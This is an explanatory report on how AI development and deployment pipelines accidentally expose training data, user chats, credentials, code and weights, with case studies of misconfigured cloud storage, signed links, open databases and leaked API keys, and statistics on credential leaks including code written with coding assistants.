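# Accidental disclosure of sensitive data by AI development and deployment pipelines

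## What is accidental disclosure, and what can an AI pipeline disclose?

Accidental disclosure means unintentionally making data readable, without any attack, by people who are not meant to see it. It happens in organisations of every sort, but AI developers have many opportunities for it because they gather very large amounts of text, some of it private, to build and run their models. They pass this text through a long series of systems and suppliers, many of which keep copies. This series is the model's pipeline, and it runs from the collected data through training and testing to a product in use. In a recent example, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published around 500,000 lines of its own code in a release of Claude Code, its tool for programmers.

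Anthropic attributed this to "human error, not a security breach". Whether that description fits depends on what was disclosed. *Personal data breaches*, a guidance page from the European Data Protection Board, defines a breach as a security incident leading to "accidental or unlawful" loss or disclosure of personal data, so accidents are not exempt. Anthropic said that its release contained no sensitive customer data. By that account, the definition does not cover the release, though it would have if the same mistake had disclosed a file of customers' chats.

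### One model, from collection to logs

Suppose a small company builds an assistant to answer questions from a health insurer's customers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on AI data (2025) follows the US standards institute NIST in dividing an AI system's life into six stages, from planning and design to operation and monitoring. It is easier to see who can read what if we instead divide the work into data collection, labelling, training, stored checkpoints, testing, packaging, serving and logging.

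During data collection, the company copies public web pages, buys licensed text and obtains several years of the insurer's call transcripts, which contain names and illnesses. Only the few engineers who clean the transcripts should be able to read them, and preferably only until they have removed the names. The programs that collect the data also contain passwords to the insurer's databases, and the engineers have no reason to see those passwords.

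In the next stage, labelling, people who often work for an outside supplier read transcripts and draft answers and mark which answers are good. Each labeller needs only the items in their own queue. The supplier also has the company's written instructions to labellers. A competitor could learn a lot from these about how the company wants its model to behave, so the supplier should share them only with its staff on that project.

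Training brings together the cleaned data, the training code and the credentials for accessing both on a cluster of processors, which may be rented. The programs must read all of this, but very few people need to. The software periodically saves the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and a late checkpoint is a working model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, notes in a study on protecting weights that most uses of a model do not require unrestricted access to read the full weights. A developer can therefore put them behind an interface that lets staff run the model without copying it.

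That arrangement suits testing, since testers only need to ask the model questions and read the answers. But their own material is sensitive. Test questions lose their value once the model has trained on them, and a list of prompts that defeat the model's safety training can help people misuse it until someone fixes the faults. The questions and the list should both stay with the testing and safety staff.

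In packaging, a build tool gathers the files that customers need and leaves out those meant only for developers. Customers, or the whole public, can read whatever is in the package, so a developer-only file included by mistake is disclosed as soon as the package is published.

Once the assistant is in use, the serving computers handle customers' messages and uploaded files, the standing instructions that the company places before every conversation, and the keys that give the servers access to the insurer's records. Each customer should see only their own conversation, and normally no person should see the keys. Logging creates another copy, because servers write requests, answers and errors to files so that engineers can trace faults. An error message can easily include a customer's question or a key. The engineers on duty need these logs for a while, and some of the logged conversations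 may also become training data for the next version.

One customer's sentence about an illness may end up in a transcript, a labeller's queue, a training set and a log, each with its own list of permitted readers. A copy may be much less secure than the original. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as one way an attacker could reach a model's weights, and copies of anything else in the pipeline create the same risk.

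### Five kinds of material

Guidelines summarised in the trade magazine Professional Security require AI providers to protect assets such as "models, data, prompts, software, documentation, logs". An AI pipeline can disclose five kinds of material based on that list: training data, user conversations, credentials, source code and internal documents, and weights. This grouping adds credentials and counts customers' prompts and the logs of them together as user conversations. Disclosing each kind does a different sort of harm, often to different people.

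A leak of training data may do the developer little harm. RAND notes that developers often scrape this data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they never had exclusive control of it. But if the insurer's transcripts leaked, the harm would fall on the people in them. The EDPB lists loss of control over personal data, discrimination, identity theft or fraud, and financial loss as possible harms. A model can also reproduce passages of its training data (memorisation), so it may disclose the data even if the training files stay private.

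Exposing user conversations causes the same kind of harm, usually in a more concentrated form. People ask assistants questions they would otherwise take to a doctor or lawyer, often including details about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to share them. Someone whose medical history is exposed cannot change it as they would a password.

Credentials are passwords, keys or tokens that give whoever holds them access to a system. Their value depends entirely on what they open, which may be nothing or may be all the other material on the list. The owner can rotate a credential, which means replacing it so that the old one stops working. This undoes the disclosure if the owner finds out before someone else uses the credential.

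Source code and internal documents matter mainly for the know-how in them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A competitor who reads about such an improvement can use it in every later model without doing the research. This requires computing power, data and engineers, and a reader without them gains much less unless they can sell the information. Code may also show an attacker how a company's internal systems connect.

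Weights need no such follow-up work. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who obtains a model's weights avoids that expense and needs only the hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. They can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer can't disable the weights as it could a leaked key. However, the weights of a leading model already ran to terabytes in 2024, whereas a key is a single line of text, and RAND expects their size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

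### Three causes

Accidents in a pipeline have three broad causes, and the examples given here for them are invented.

A configuration error is a setting that grants more access than its owner intended. For example, an engineer might share a folder of transcripts with a labelling supplier using the "anyone with the link" setting. Anyone who finds the link can then read the transcripts.

A removed safeguard is a check that helped keep data from becoming public until someone switched it off, skipped it or weakened it. For example, a developer might turn off a slow script that scans each release for passwords, and a release two weeks later could then include a password.

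In a mode-switching failure, a system is in one state (public, debug, unencrypted) while its users or other systems act as if it were in another. For example, a server might run in debug mode during tests, writing every message in full to a log that the whole company can open. If its operators wrongly believe they have turned debug mode off and give customers access, the customers' messages will be written to that log too.

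The differences affect how easily each error can be found. A review of settings can find the shared folder but would miss the problem with the release script, whose settings may all be correct apart from the missing scan. The debug log is harder still, because each setting may be right for some state of the system, and the error is that people are mistaken about which state it is in. Real cases often combine the causes. The engineer's link might have been harmless if an administrator had not lifted a company-wide ban on public links for a weekend's migration, and the engineer might have noticed the problem if the folder's page had not still carried the label "private". Calling this a configuration error is accurate but leaves out the lifted ban and the misleading label.

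### Failing open and failing closed

Checks can themselves break. If the password scan crashes halfway through, the release system must either stop the release or let it proceed. A system fails closed if it blocks access or publication when a check breaks or is missing, and fails open if it allows access or publication anyway.

MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in the US non-profit's catalogue of software weaknesses, describes failing open as a design flaw. A product fails open when an error makes it fall back to a less secure state than necessary, such as using the weakest encryption available or the most permissive access rules. One of MITRE's examples is a network switch, a device that uses a table of addresses to send each message only to the machine it is meant for. When the table overflows, the switch may start sending every message to every machine. The network keeps working, but an eavesdropper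 on any connected machine can read the traffic.

According to MITRE, designers build systems this way because they typically want the product to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. Failing closed blocks releases and locks out users, and in some settings, such as an emergency ward that needs patient records, a lockout could do more harm than an exposure. The choice is easier in most of an AI pipeline, since a release that goes out a day late rarely hurts anyone. MITRE also recommends dividing a system into parts so that a failure in one does not affect the whole, which makes failing closed less disruptive.

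The same choice arises when nothing has crashed but someone has forgotten something. An allowlist lets through only what is on it, while an exclusion list blocks only what is on it. If someone leaves a necessary file off an allowlist, the product breaks, a user complains, and a developer corrects the list the same day. If someone leaves a secret file off an exclusion list, the product still works, so no one inside the company has any reason to look for the mistake.

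### Theft, deliberate leaks and "data leakage"

Theft often starts with an accidental disclosure. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including exposed credentials and incorrect configuration, either of which can start as an honest mistake. If a company mistakenly leaves a key on a public web page, it has accidentally disclosed the key. If a stranger then uses the key to copy the model, the loss of the weights is theft rather than accidental disclosure, however careless the company was.

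Accidental disclosure differs from a deliberate insider leak in intent. Both may expose the same file to the same readers, but a check that catches mistakes will seldom stop an employee who knows about it and wants to evade it. Staff also disclose information accidentally when they talk. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted regarded casual conversations and conference talks as a major risk, because some valuable techniques can be explained in a few sentences. These disclosures do not pass through a pipeline, and no technical setting would have prevented them.

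In an extraction attack, the attacker uses the model's normal interface to ask many carefully chosen questions, aiming to draw out its training text or build an imitation of the model. A disclosure is accidental when the model repeats a stranger's phone number to a customer who asked about something else. The same answer given to someone who set out to obtain the number is the result of an attack.

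In machine learning, "data leakage" usually means that information from the test data has reached the training process, so the test overstates the model's performance, not that confidential data has been disclosed. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, demonstrate this with random numbers. They generate 200 rows with 10,000 columns, randomly assign each row to one of two classes, keep the 25 columns that best match the classes, and only then split the rows into a training set and a test set. No model can do better than chance on such data, yet the reported accuracy is 76 per cent because the test rows were used to choose the columns. Yang and colleagues found leakage of this general kind in nearly 30 per cent of more than 100,000 public notebooks (documents in which data scientists write and run code). Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023),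 in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, describe a study that claimed 91 per cent accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans and was retracted because of this kind of leakage.

None of these mistakes reveals anything to an outsider. However, an accidental disclosure can cause leakage in the machine-learning sense, as when a company mistakenly publishes its secret test questions and a later model trains on a web page that contains them.

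### Exposure without a known reader

Companies that discover an exposure often find no sign that anyone copied the data, but this is weak evidence that no one did. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner has to rely on access logs, and the system may not have recorded who read the file or may have deleted the records before anyone checked. Any logs that exist may show that an automated crawler visited, but not who later read its copy. Fixing the exposure also does not delete copies already made.

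US health law handles the uncertainty by presuming that an impermissible disclosure of unsecured health information is a breach. This presumption is in the *Breach Notification Rule*, which the Department of Health and Human Services enforces. Under the regulation (published online in the eCFR), an organisation can rebut the presumption with a risk assessment that shows a low probability that the information has been compromised. The rule also exempts a disclosure if the organisation believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have retained the information. This exemption might cover a page glimpsed on a screen, but it would be much harder to claim for a file left open on the internet for a month. The organisation that held the records bears the burden of proof, and it is usually the only party that could have kept access logs.

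## How does a storage setting expose private data?

AI companies keep much of their data in cloud storage, which is disk space rented from a provider such as Microsoft or Amazon and accessed over the internet. Anyone on the internet can send a request to this storage, and a few settings determine whether the request succeeds. One wrong setting can expose every file it covers, and there may be millions of them.

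### Accounts, containers and files

In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a storage account holds containers, which work much like folders, and each container holds files. Microsoft's *Configure anonymous read access for containers and blobs* explains how one setting on the account and another on the container together determine what an anonymous user can read.

Suppose a stranger asks for a file without giving a password or any other credential. If the account disallows anonymous access, the request fails whatever the container's setting. If the account allows it, the outcome depends on the container, which has one of three access levels:

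- **Private:** Azure refuses the request. New containers start at this level.
- **Blob** (Microsoft's word for a stored file): the stranger can read any file whose exact address they know, but can't list the files.
- **Container:** the stranger can list every file in the container and read them all.

A request that carries a credential follows a different path. Azure then ignores the anonymous-access settings and checks what the credential permits.

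Azure has no setting that makes an individual file public. If a company opens a container to share one picture, every other file in the container becomes public too. Microsoft therefore advises customers to keep public containers in a separate account and to disallow anonymous access everywhere else. Amazon's storage service, S3, has let owners set permissions on individual files through access control lists. These allow narrower sharing, but an owner who wants to know what is public may have to check every file. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced in *Heads-Up* that new buckets (Amazon's term for containers) would have these lists turned off from April 2023.

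In 2026, an open Azure storage container exposed data from customers of 302.ai, which resells access to many developers' models through one service. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*, an investigation by the news site's researchers, reports that the container held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes. Pictures, video and audio took up nearly all the space, but the more sensitive material was in over 144,000 chat logs, some containing home addresses and birth dates, and more than 26,000 conversation archives. Some logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex-doll maker whose customers had probably never heard of 302.ai.

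Cybernews is the only source for these figures because Univerads Technology, the Hong Kong company that develops 302.ai, did not respond to its researchers. Cybernews does not name the container's access level, but its researchers could count the files, which suggests that they could list them and that the container was at the most open level. The company may have opened the container so that customers' browsers could load generated pictures directly, and kept the chat logs in the same place, but no one has confirmed this.

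The researchers found the store on 2 August, told the company on 11 August and saw on 8 September that public access had been closed. No one outside the company knows when the store became publicly accessible. TechRadar's October article, *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, credits the company with a "prompt response", though up to four weeks passed between the warning and the closure.

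### Signed links

An Azure signed link is a better way to share a file with one outside partner than opening the container to everyone. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* defines such a link as a web address that grants restricted rights to stored data for a set period.

The link's address contains its permissions. In an example from Microsoft's *Discover shared access signatures*, separate fields give the rights granted, the start time, the end time eight hours later and the kind of resource, here a single file. Another field holds a cryptographic signature, which the link's creator makes with a secret key. Azure checks the signature, so a recipient can't extend the link by editing the end time. But an ordinary link of this kind works for anyone who has the address, including people the recipient forwards it to.

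In July 2020, researchers in Microsoft's AI division published a signed link on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that others could download their image-recognition models. The link gave access to the entire storage account. Wiz, the cloud-security firm that found the link in June 2023, reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. Wiz found that the backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

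Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the link was too permissive and exposed the two backups and the messages. The company said that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It did not say how much data was exposed or mention passwords, so those details come only from Wiz. Neither company says whether the passwords still worked, which makes the assurance about internal services hard to assess.

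Whoever made the link set its scope and permissions too broadly and its expiry date too late. The link should have given read-only access to the models alone, but it gave full control, so a stranger could have deleted files or replaced the models with versions that run malicious code on users' computers. Wiz describes this as a possibility and does not report that anyone did it.

The link was originally set to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October someone changed the end date to 2051, probably because the download had stopped working. If so, the expiry had ended the exposure as intended, and a routine repair reopened it. Microsoft disabled the link on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz's report and almost three years after the link was first published. The backups may have been exposed for less time, since neither company says when they were added to the account.

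To withdraw a signed link, the owner ordinarily has to rotate the account's key, which breaks every application using that key, according to Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies*. Some links can instead refer to a policy stored on the server, which the owner can change later, but links that cover a whole account can't. Microsoft recommends that all signed links expire within an hour. A public download page needs an address that keeps working, so under that rule the researchers would have needed another way to share their models. Wiz recommends a dedicated account for anything a company shares with outsiders. That would have kept the backups out of reach even if the researchers had made the same mistake with the link.

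### Public by default

Azure containers are private by default. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that the system Anthropic used to publish its website instead made every uploaded file public unless someone set it to private. Unpublished drafts did not appear on the website, but anyone who knew how to query the underlying store could still retrieve them.

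Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge who reviewed the material at Fortune's request, found close to 3,000 unpublished files. Many were unused banners and logos. Others described a private retreat for chief executives and an unreleased model, which the documents called Anthropic's most capable so far. Fortune told Anthropic about the problem on 26 March 2026, and the company restricted access the same day. Neither Fortune nor Anthropic has said how long the files had been publicly accessible.

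Anthropic attributed the exposure to "human error in the CMS [content management system] configuration". It described the files as early drafts and said that they did not involve customer data or its core infrastructure. Someone did fail to restrict the files, but this default requires employees to remember the setting for every sensitive upload. If they forget once in a hundred times, a thousand sensitive uploads will produce about ten exposures and, as with an exclusion list, no malfunction will alert staff to them.

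The large storage providers have made their defaults stricter. Amazon's buckets have always been private by default, and since April 2023 each new bucket has also had a block that rejects attempts to make it public. An owner who wants a public bucket must first remove the block, which requires a specific permission. *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts* (Chakraborti, 2023) announced a similar change at Microsoft, under which new accounts disallow anonymous access unless the owner allows it. These changes did not make existing public storage private. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) states that existing buckets are unaffected, so a bucket that someone opened years ago and forgot would have stayed open.

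### Databases without a working login

A database runs on a server and receives requests through a numbered port. Its owner decides which computers can reach the port and whether the database requires a login. In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could access without a login. One table held over a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text.

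Fortune (2025) reported the discovery that month and attributed the details to Wiz, which also said that DeepSeek secured the database promptly. The oldest log entry dated from 6 January, but this does not establish how long the database was open, because the owner may have deleted older entries or the database may have been private when the first ones arrived. Wiz warned that an attacker might have been able to read passwords and other files on the server, depending on its configuration. The researchers did not test this because they ran only queries that listed what was there.

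A database can also require a login but let anyone obtain one. Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* describes a fault in Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and stores the conversations itself. A researcher known as Harry said he could reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and he examined a sample of over a million to confirm the scope. The app used Firebase, Google's service for app developers. According to the Russian security magazine Хакер's *Приватные чаты пользователей приложения Chat & Ask AI попали в открытый доступ* (2026), the Firebase settings let anyone become an authenticated user and reach the stored messages. The app's developer, Codeway, fixed the fault within hours of Harry's report on 20 January 2026.

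### Defaults, choices and what the owners could see

Anthropic's exposure is the only one of the four main cases that clearly began with an unsafe default. At Microsoft, someone chose the link's scope and end date, although Azure made the mistake easier by not limiting how long such a link could last. Every Azure container starts private, so if 302.ai's container allowed anonymous access, a person or a script must have changed its setting. If the account was created after the 2023 change, they would also have had to allow anonymous access on the account. But Univerads dates from 2020, so its account may be older than the change. Wiz does not say whether DeepSeek's database had never required a login or someone had turned the login off.

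Private-by-default storage would have protected Anthropic's drafts, but people bypassed that default in the Microsoft and 302.ai cases. They may have had good reasons to share some of the data, but their mistake was sharing the rest of the container or account too.

The owners also differed in how easily they could have noticed the exposure. If 302.ai's container was set to allow anonymous access, its staff could have seen this in Azure's control panel or run a short command to list the access level of every container in the account. Microsoft's storage administrators had no similar list of signed links. Users create account-wide links on their own computers, and Azure keeps no record of this, so the account still looked private on inspection.

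Microsoft scans its public code for exposed credentials. The scan detected this link, but Microsoft wrongly classed the finding as a false alarm. The company says it has since corrected the underlying fault and broadened its checks to cover links with excessive permissions or distant expiry dates.

Anthropic and DeepSeek could have discovered their exposures by requesting their own data from outside the company without logging in. Everyday use would not have revealed either problem, because a website can display its pages and a database can collect logs normally even when strangers can access the private data they store.

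### How outsiders find open stores

Strangers can find publicly accessible storage even if no search engine lists it. Storage addresses follow fixed patterns, so a program can try many likely names and record which ones respond. Wiz found Microsoft's link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. For DeepSeek, its researchers started from the company's name and identified about 30 web addresses under its main domain, most of which appeared harmless. They then checked ports other than the two that websites normally use and found two unusual ones that led to the database. Wiz says it found the database within minutes.

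Scanning also works on thousands of products at once when they share a database service. Harry built a tool to check apps for the Firebase fault and found it in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he tested. Хакер's report does not explain how he chose the 200, so the proportion may not hold for apps in general. It also says that the security firm Trail of Bits used Claude to build a scanner for the same weakness in 30 minutes. Nolan notes that AI coding tools make it easier to search public systems for files their owners have overlooked.

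Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports a much larger scan by Crissy Field, a German security firm. The scan covered 159,041 projects from a public web archive, all made with Lovable, a tool that builds web applications from plain-language instructions. Of these, 34,545 stored data with a service called Supabase, and 24,664 of those (71 per cent) returned records without a login. The researchers attributed the exposures to missing or incomplete rules about who may read each row of a database. Lovable responded that the problem affects Supabase users more widely.

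The 71 per cent figure probably overstates the number of leaks, since some records, such as a restaurant's menu, are meant to be public. Email addresses usually aren't, and the researchers could read them on 7,403 sites, about a fifth of those using Supabase. They obtained this data by sending read-only requests with the key that each site gives to every visitor's browser.

### What "no evidence of access" is worth

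Cybernews said it had no evidence that malicious actors had accessed 302.ai's data, but acknowledged that others could have found it. This offers 302.ai's customers little reassurance, because outside researchers would not normally see a store's access logs. TechRadar asked whether anyone else had found or copied the files, and thought an answer highly unlikely.

The owner may not know whether anyone accessed the private data either. Wiz explains that Azure customers have to turn on detailed logging separately for each storage account and pay more as the number of requests rises. By default, Azure keeps only summary figures, for up to 93 days. Microsoft's link was public for 1,069 days, so those figures would have covered less than a tenth of that period. They would also have included legitimate downloads, since people fetching the models used the same link that exposed the backups.

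Microsoft said its investigation found "no risk to customers", but it did not claim that Wiz was the only outsider to read the files. Its statement could be true because of what the backups contained, no matter who copied them.

A lack of evidence that anyone read the data is more reassuring if the logs were likely to record a reader. Suppose, for illustration, that there was an even chance that a stranger had copied a store. If the logs would have revealed nine out of ten such copiers, finding no trace lowers the chance from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If they would have revealed only one in ten, the chance falls to about 47 per cent. With no logs, it stays at 50 per cent.

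## How do credentials escape, and what do they open?

A leaked credential often opens a different system from the one where a stranger finds it, as Microsoft's signed link on GitHub did. Most leaked credentials are simpler than that link, just random strings, usually called API keys or tokens, that a program sends to an online service to identify its account.

### From a line of code to a lasting copy

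Suppose an engineer is writing a script that summarises documents with a commercial model. The script needs a key, and the quickest way to supply it is to paste it into the code, which programmers call hardcoding. Having the script fetch the key from a separate store would be safer, but that takes longer to set up, and the engineer expects to throw the script away. A notebook adds another risk because it saves the program's output with the code, so a key that the engineer printed while debugging may still be in the file.

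The engineer then saves the script to a repository, a project folder whose past versions the program Git keeps. Each saved change is called a commit. If the repository is on GitHub and public, or becomes public later, anyone can read the key. A week later a colleague notices the key, deletes the line and commits the corrected script. GitHub now shows the script without the key, but Git still has the earlier commit so that programmers can return to old versions, and a stranger can open that commit in a few clicks.

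The engineer can also remove the commit by rewriting the repository's history, but GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that the commit may remain accessible in other people's copies, in GitHub's cached pages and through any pull request (a proposal to merge changes) that refers to it.

Deleting a whole copy may not help either. A fork is a copy of a repository under another GitHub account. All forks of a project belong to one network with shared data, so a commit can remain after the fork it was made in is deleted. Users tend to think of a fork as completely separate, Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security, which makes tools for finding credentials, explained in IT Brew's *Watch out data from deleted GitHub repositories might remain online forever* (2024). Leon writes in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, a post for the same company, that GitHub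 knows about this and intends it. According to The Stack, Truffle Security found 40 keys belonging to an unnamed AI company in a deleted fork.

Some keys become public without appearing in a repository. Before a website goes live, a build tool combines its code and settings into files for visitors' browsers, and a wrong setting can make the tool include a key that should have stayed on the server. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services and found 1,748 that worked, including 181 for OpenAI. Sixty-two per cent of the exposures in JavaScript, the code that browsers run, appeared only in these finished files, so a search of the repositories would have missed them.

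### Why rotation works, and why owners put it off

The owner of a leaked key can rarely find and delete every copy, because a stranger may have saved the page or a crawler may have collected it for a training set. Rotating the key, which means revoking it and issuing a new one, makes all the copies useless. GitHub's security guide, as quoted by the security vendor Nightfall, tells users to treat anything they have sent to GitHub as compromised: "If you committed a key, generate a new one."

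Many owners don't do this. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked credentials, retested a set of leaked credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). GitGuardian thinks owners fear breaking their own systems, because by the time they discover a leak, the same key may be in several repositories, build systems and suppliers' settings. It also examined data that malware had gathered from 6,943 machines and found that each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

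Other owners don't know about the leak. The keys that Demir and colleagues found had been exposed for an average of 12 months, but about half disappeared from the websites within two weeks of the researchers' first emails.

### The xAI key

In the best-documented case at an AI developer, a leaked key still worked almost two months after the employee who leaked it was warned. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that a technical employee of xAI, which develops the Grok models, had left the key in a public GitHub repository. GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March 2025. On 30 April the key still worked, so GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, which told GitGuardian to use the company's bug-reporting programme. The repository disappeared a few hours later. KrebsOnSecurity did not report when xAI revoked the key, and anyone who had copied it could have kept using it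 until then.

The key let its holder use xAI's interface as if they were the employee. GitGuardian found that it gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models (those trained further for a particular purpose). These included an unreleased version of Grok, a research version, one called "tweet-rejector" and one with SpaceX in its name. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian said it looked as though xAI had trained some of the models on data from SpaceX and Tesla, but xAI did not comment.

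Philippe Caturegli, the security consultant who first publicised the leak, saw no indication that the key gave access to users' data. He worried that the models might reveal details of internal projects in their answers.

xAI had a similar leak that July. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's DOGE, had published a key to more than four dozen of its models. Elez did not work for xAI, so the company was also relying on people outside its own staff to protect its keys.

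### Querying a model and downloading it

Both xAI keys let strangers send text to models and receive answers. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and the developer can record what a stranger asks, limit the number of requests and revoke the key. The stranger may still learn a good deal about an unreleased model's abilities and, with enough of its answers, could train an imitation.

A key that lets a stranger download the weights is much more serious, because the stranger keeps them after the developer revokes the key. KrebsOnSecurity does not report that either key allowed downloads.

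A key's permissions depend on the service and on the rights its owner gave it. A key for a chat interface usually allows only queries, but a token for Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share model files, may well allow downloads. In its *Exposure Report*, Wiz said it had found an unnamed AI company's Hugging Face token in a deleted fork, and that the token allowed "access to about 1K private models". This leak is potentially more serious than the xAI case, but Wiz did not say whether a stranger could have downloaded the models or how valuable they were. Many were probably experiments or minor variants.

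### Wiz's study of 50 AI companies

Wiz reported the token in a November 2025 study of the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. It left out the few with no GitHub presence and searched the others' full commit histories, forks (including deleted ones), gists (short pieces of code that users share on GitHub) and logs from automated jobs. It also searched the personal repositories of employees and contributors, whom it identified partly from the companies' public member lists and followers. Wiz found verified leaks at 65 per cent of the companies.

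One of these companies had no public repositories of its own, only 14 members with GitHub accounts. Employees at the company with the Hugging Face token had also leaked keys for Weights & Biases, a service for tracking training runs. Wiz says these keys exposed "the training data for many private models", but the service mainly records settings and results, so this may mean details of the training rather than the texts themselves. Anyone with the keys leaked at LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, could list the organisation's members.

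LangChain fixed its leak promptly, but almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies either failed to arrive or received no reply.

Wiz's 65 per cent figure applies only to companies "with a GitHub footprint", as SecurityWeek puts it, although Wiz's own summary could be read as covering all 50. If five of the 50 had no footprint, for example, about 29 companies would have leaked credentials, or 58 per cent of the list. Wiz sells security products and began with the hypothesis that any AI company with enough activity on GitHub had exposed credentials. It verified the leaks, but its figure treats a company that leaked one employee's minor key the same as one that leaked a key to a thousand models. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI companies are more careless than other software companies.

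### How many credentials leak

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34 per cent more than in 2024. The total rose because the number of commits grew by 43 per cent. By these figures, the rate fell slightly, from about 16 leaked credentials per 1,000 commits in 2024 to about 15 in 2025.

Leaked keys for AI services rose faster, by 81 per cent to about 1.28 million, including 113,000 for DeepSeek. GitHub automatically blocks many familiar types of key, but a new provider's keys can get through until someone adds their format. GitGuardian added many AI-related detectors in 2025, which may explain some of the increase.

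*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, a 2026 paper on how AI agents handle keys, calls GitGuardian's count "a vendor measurement, not a census". The total depends on what the company's software recognises and how it treats duplicates. The paper cites GitGuardian's original figure of 23.8 million for 2024. GitGuardian has since improved its filter for false alarms and now gives about 21 million for that year.

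An unverified count of leaked keys can consist mostly of false alarms. The software that Demir and colleagues used flagged about two million possible keys, but the services confirmed only 0.09 per cent of them. Nearly all the rejected keys came from a loose pattern for GitHub tokens that also matched ordinary tracking codes. The OpenAI pattern was much more accurate, as 181 of the 1,037 possible keys it flagged worked.

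Private repositories are more likely than public ones to contain credentials. GitGuardian found credentials in 32.2 per cent of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6 per cent of public ones, and suggests that developers take less care when they expect only colleagues to read the code. Publishing a project that began as internal is therefore risky, because its history may contain keys that no one has looked at for years.

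### Does AI-assisted code leak more?

GitGuardian identified commits made with Claude Code by looking for a line that names the assistant as co-author. In 2025, 3.2 per cent of these commits leaked a credential, compared with 1.5 per cent of all public commits. GitGuardian's monthly rate for Claude Code commits peaked at 31 leaked credentials per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working without AI.

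These figures are inconsistent, because a yearly average of 32 per 1,000 can't be higher than the rate in the worst month. The low rate in December, when developers made over two million of the commits, should have pulled the average down further. GitGuardian presumably counted the two in different ways, but it does not explain how. The monthly fall is therefore better evidence of a trend than the yearly figure is of a doubled risk.

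Commit size may explain much of the difference. From April, Claude Code commits had about twice as many lines as the average, so each had roughly twice as many chances to include a credential.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests by five coding agents with pull requests by people in public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Text that looked like a hardcoded credential appeared in 0.9 per cent of the agents' requests and 2.2 per cent of the people's. The rate was 0.5 per cent for OpenAI's Codex and 3.3 per cent for Claude Code. But the sample included only 241 requests from Claude Code, so its rate represents about eight cases. Claude Code's requests were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people. Kraishan did not test whether any of the credentials worked, so the figures may include dummy passwords.

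Developers in both studies chose when to use an agent and for what, so neither study is an experiment. They may give agents routine tasks that need no keys, which would make the agents look safer than they are. Beginners, who would have leaked keys anyway, may also rely on agents more. The evidence therefore does not establish that AI assistance itself makes leaks more likely. Both sets of data also end in 2025, before the current assistants were released.

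### Keys in assistants' settings files

Coding assistants have also created new places where keys can end up. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs an unfamiliar command on the user's computer. If the user chooses "allow always", it saves the exact command, including any key it contains, in a hidden settings file in the project's folder.

Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* explains how developers then publish this file by mistake through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. An exclusion list can keep files out of a package, but it covers Claude Code's folder only if developers add it. An allowlist leaves the folder out by default.

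Lakera checked about 46,500 new or updated packages and found the settings file in 428. In 30 of those, the file contained credentials. SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (2026) reported the research in April and credited it to Check Point.

The credentials included GitHub and Hugging Face tokens, and tokens for publishing on npm. A stranger with an npm publishing token could release a malicious update under the developer's name. Marking a published version as outdated does not delete it, so developers need to rotate any key it contains.

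Assistants can also leak keys through the settings files that connect them to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools. Of these, 88 per cent needed credentials and 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or tokens. GitGuardian found 24,008 credentials in MCP settings files on public GitHub in 2025, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. It partly blames official setup guides, which often tell users to paste their keys into the file. Wiz's study found that the voice-generation company ElevenLabs had leaked one of its own keys this way.

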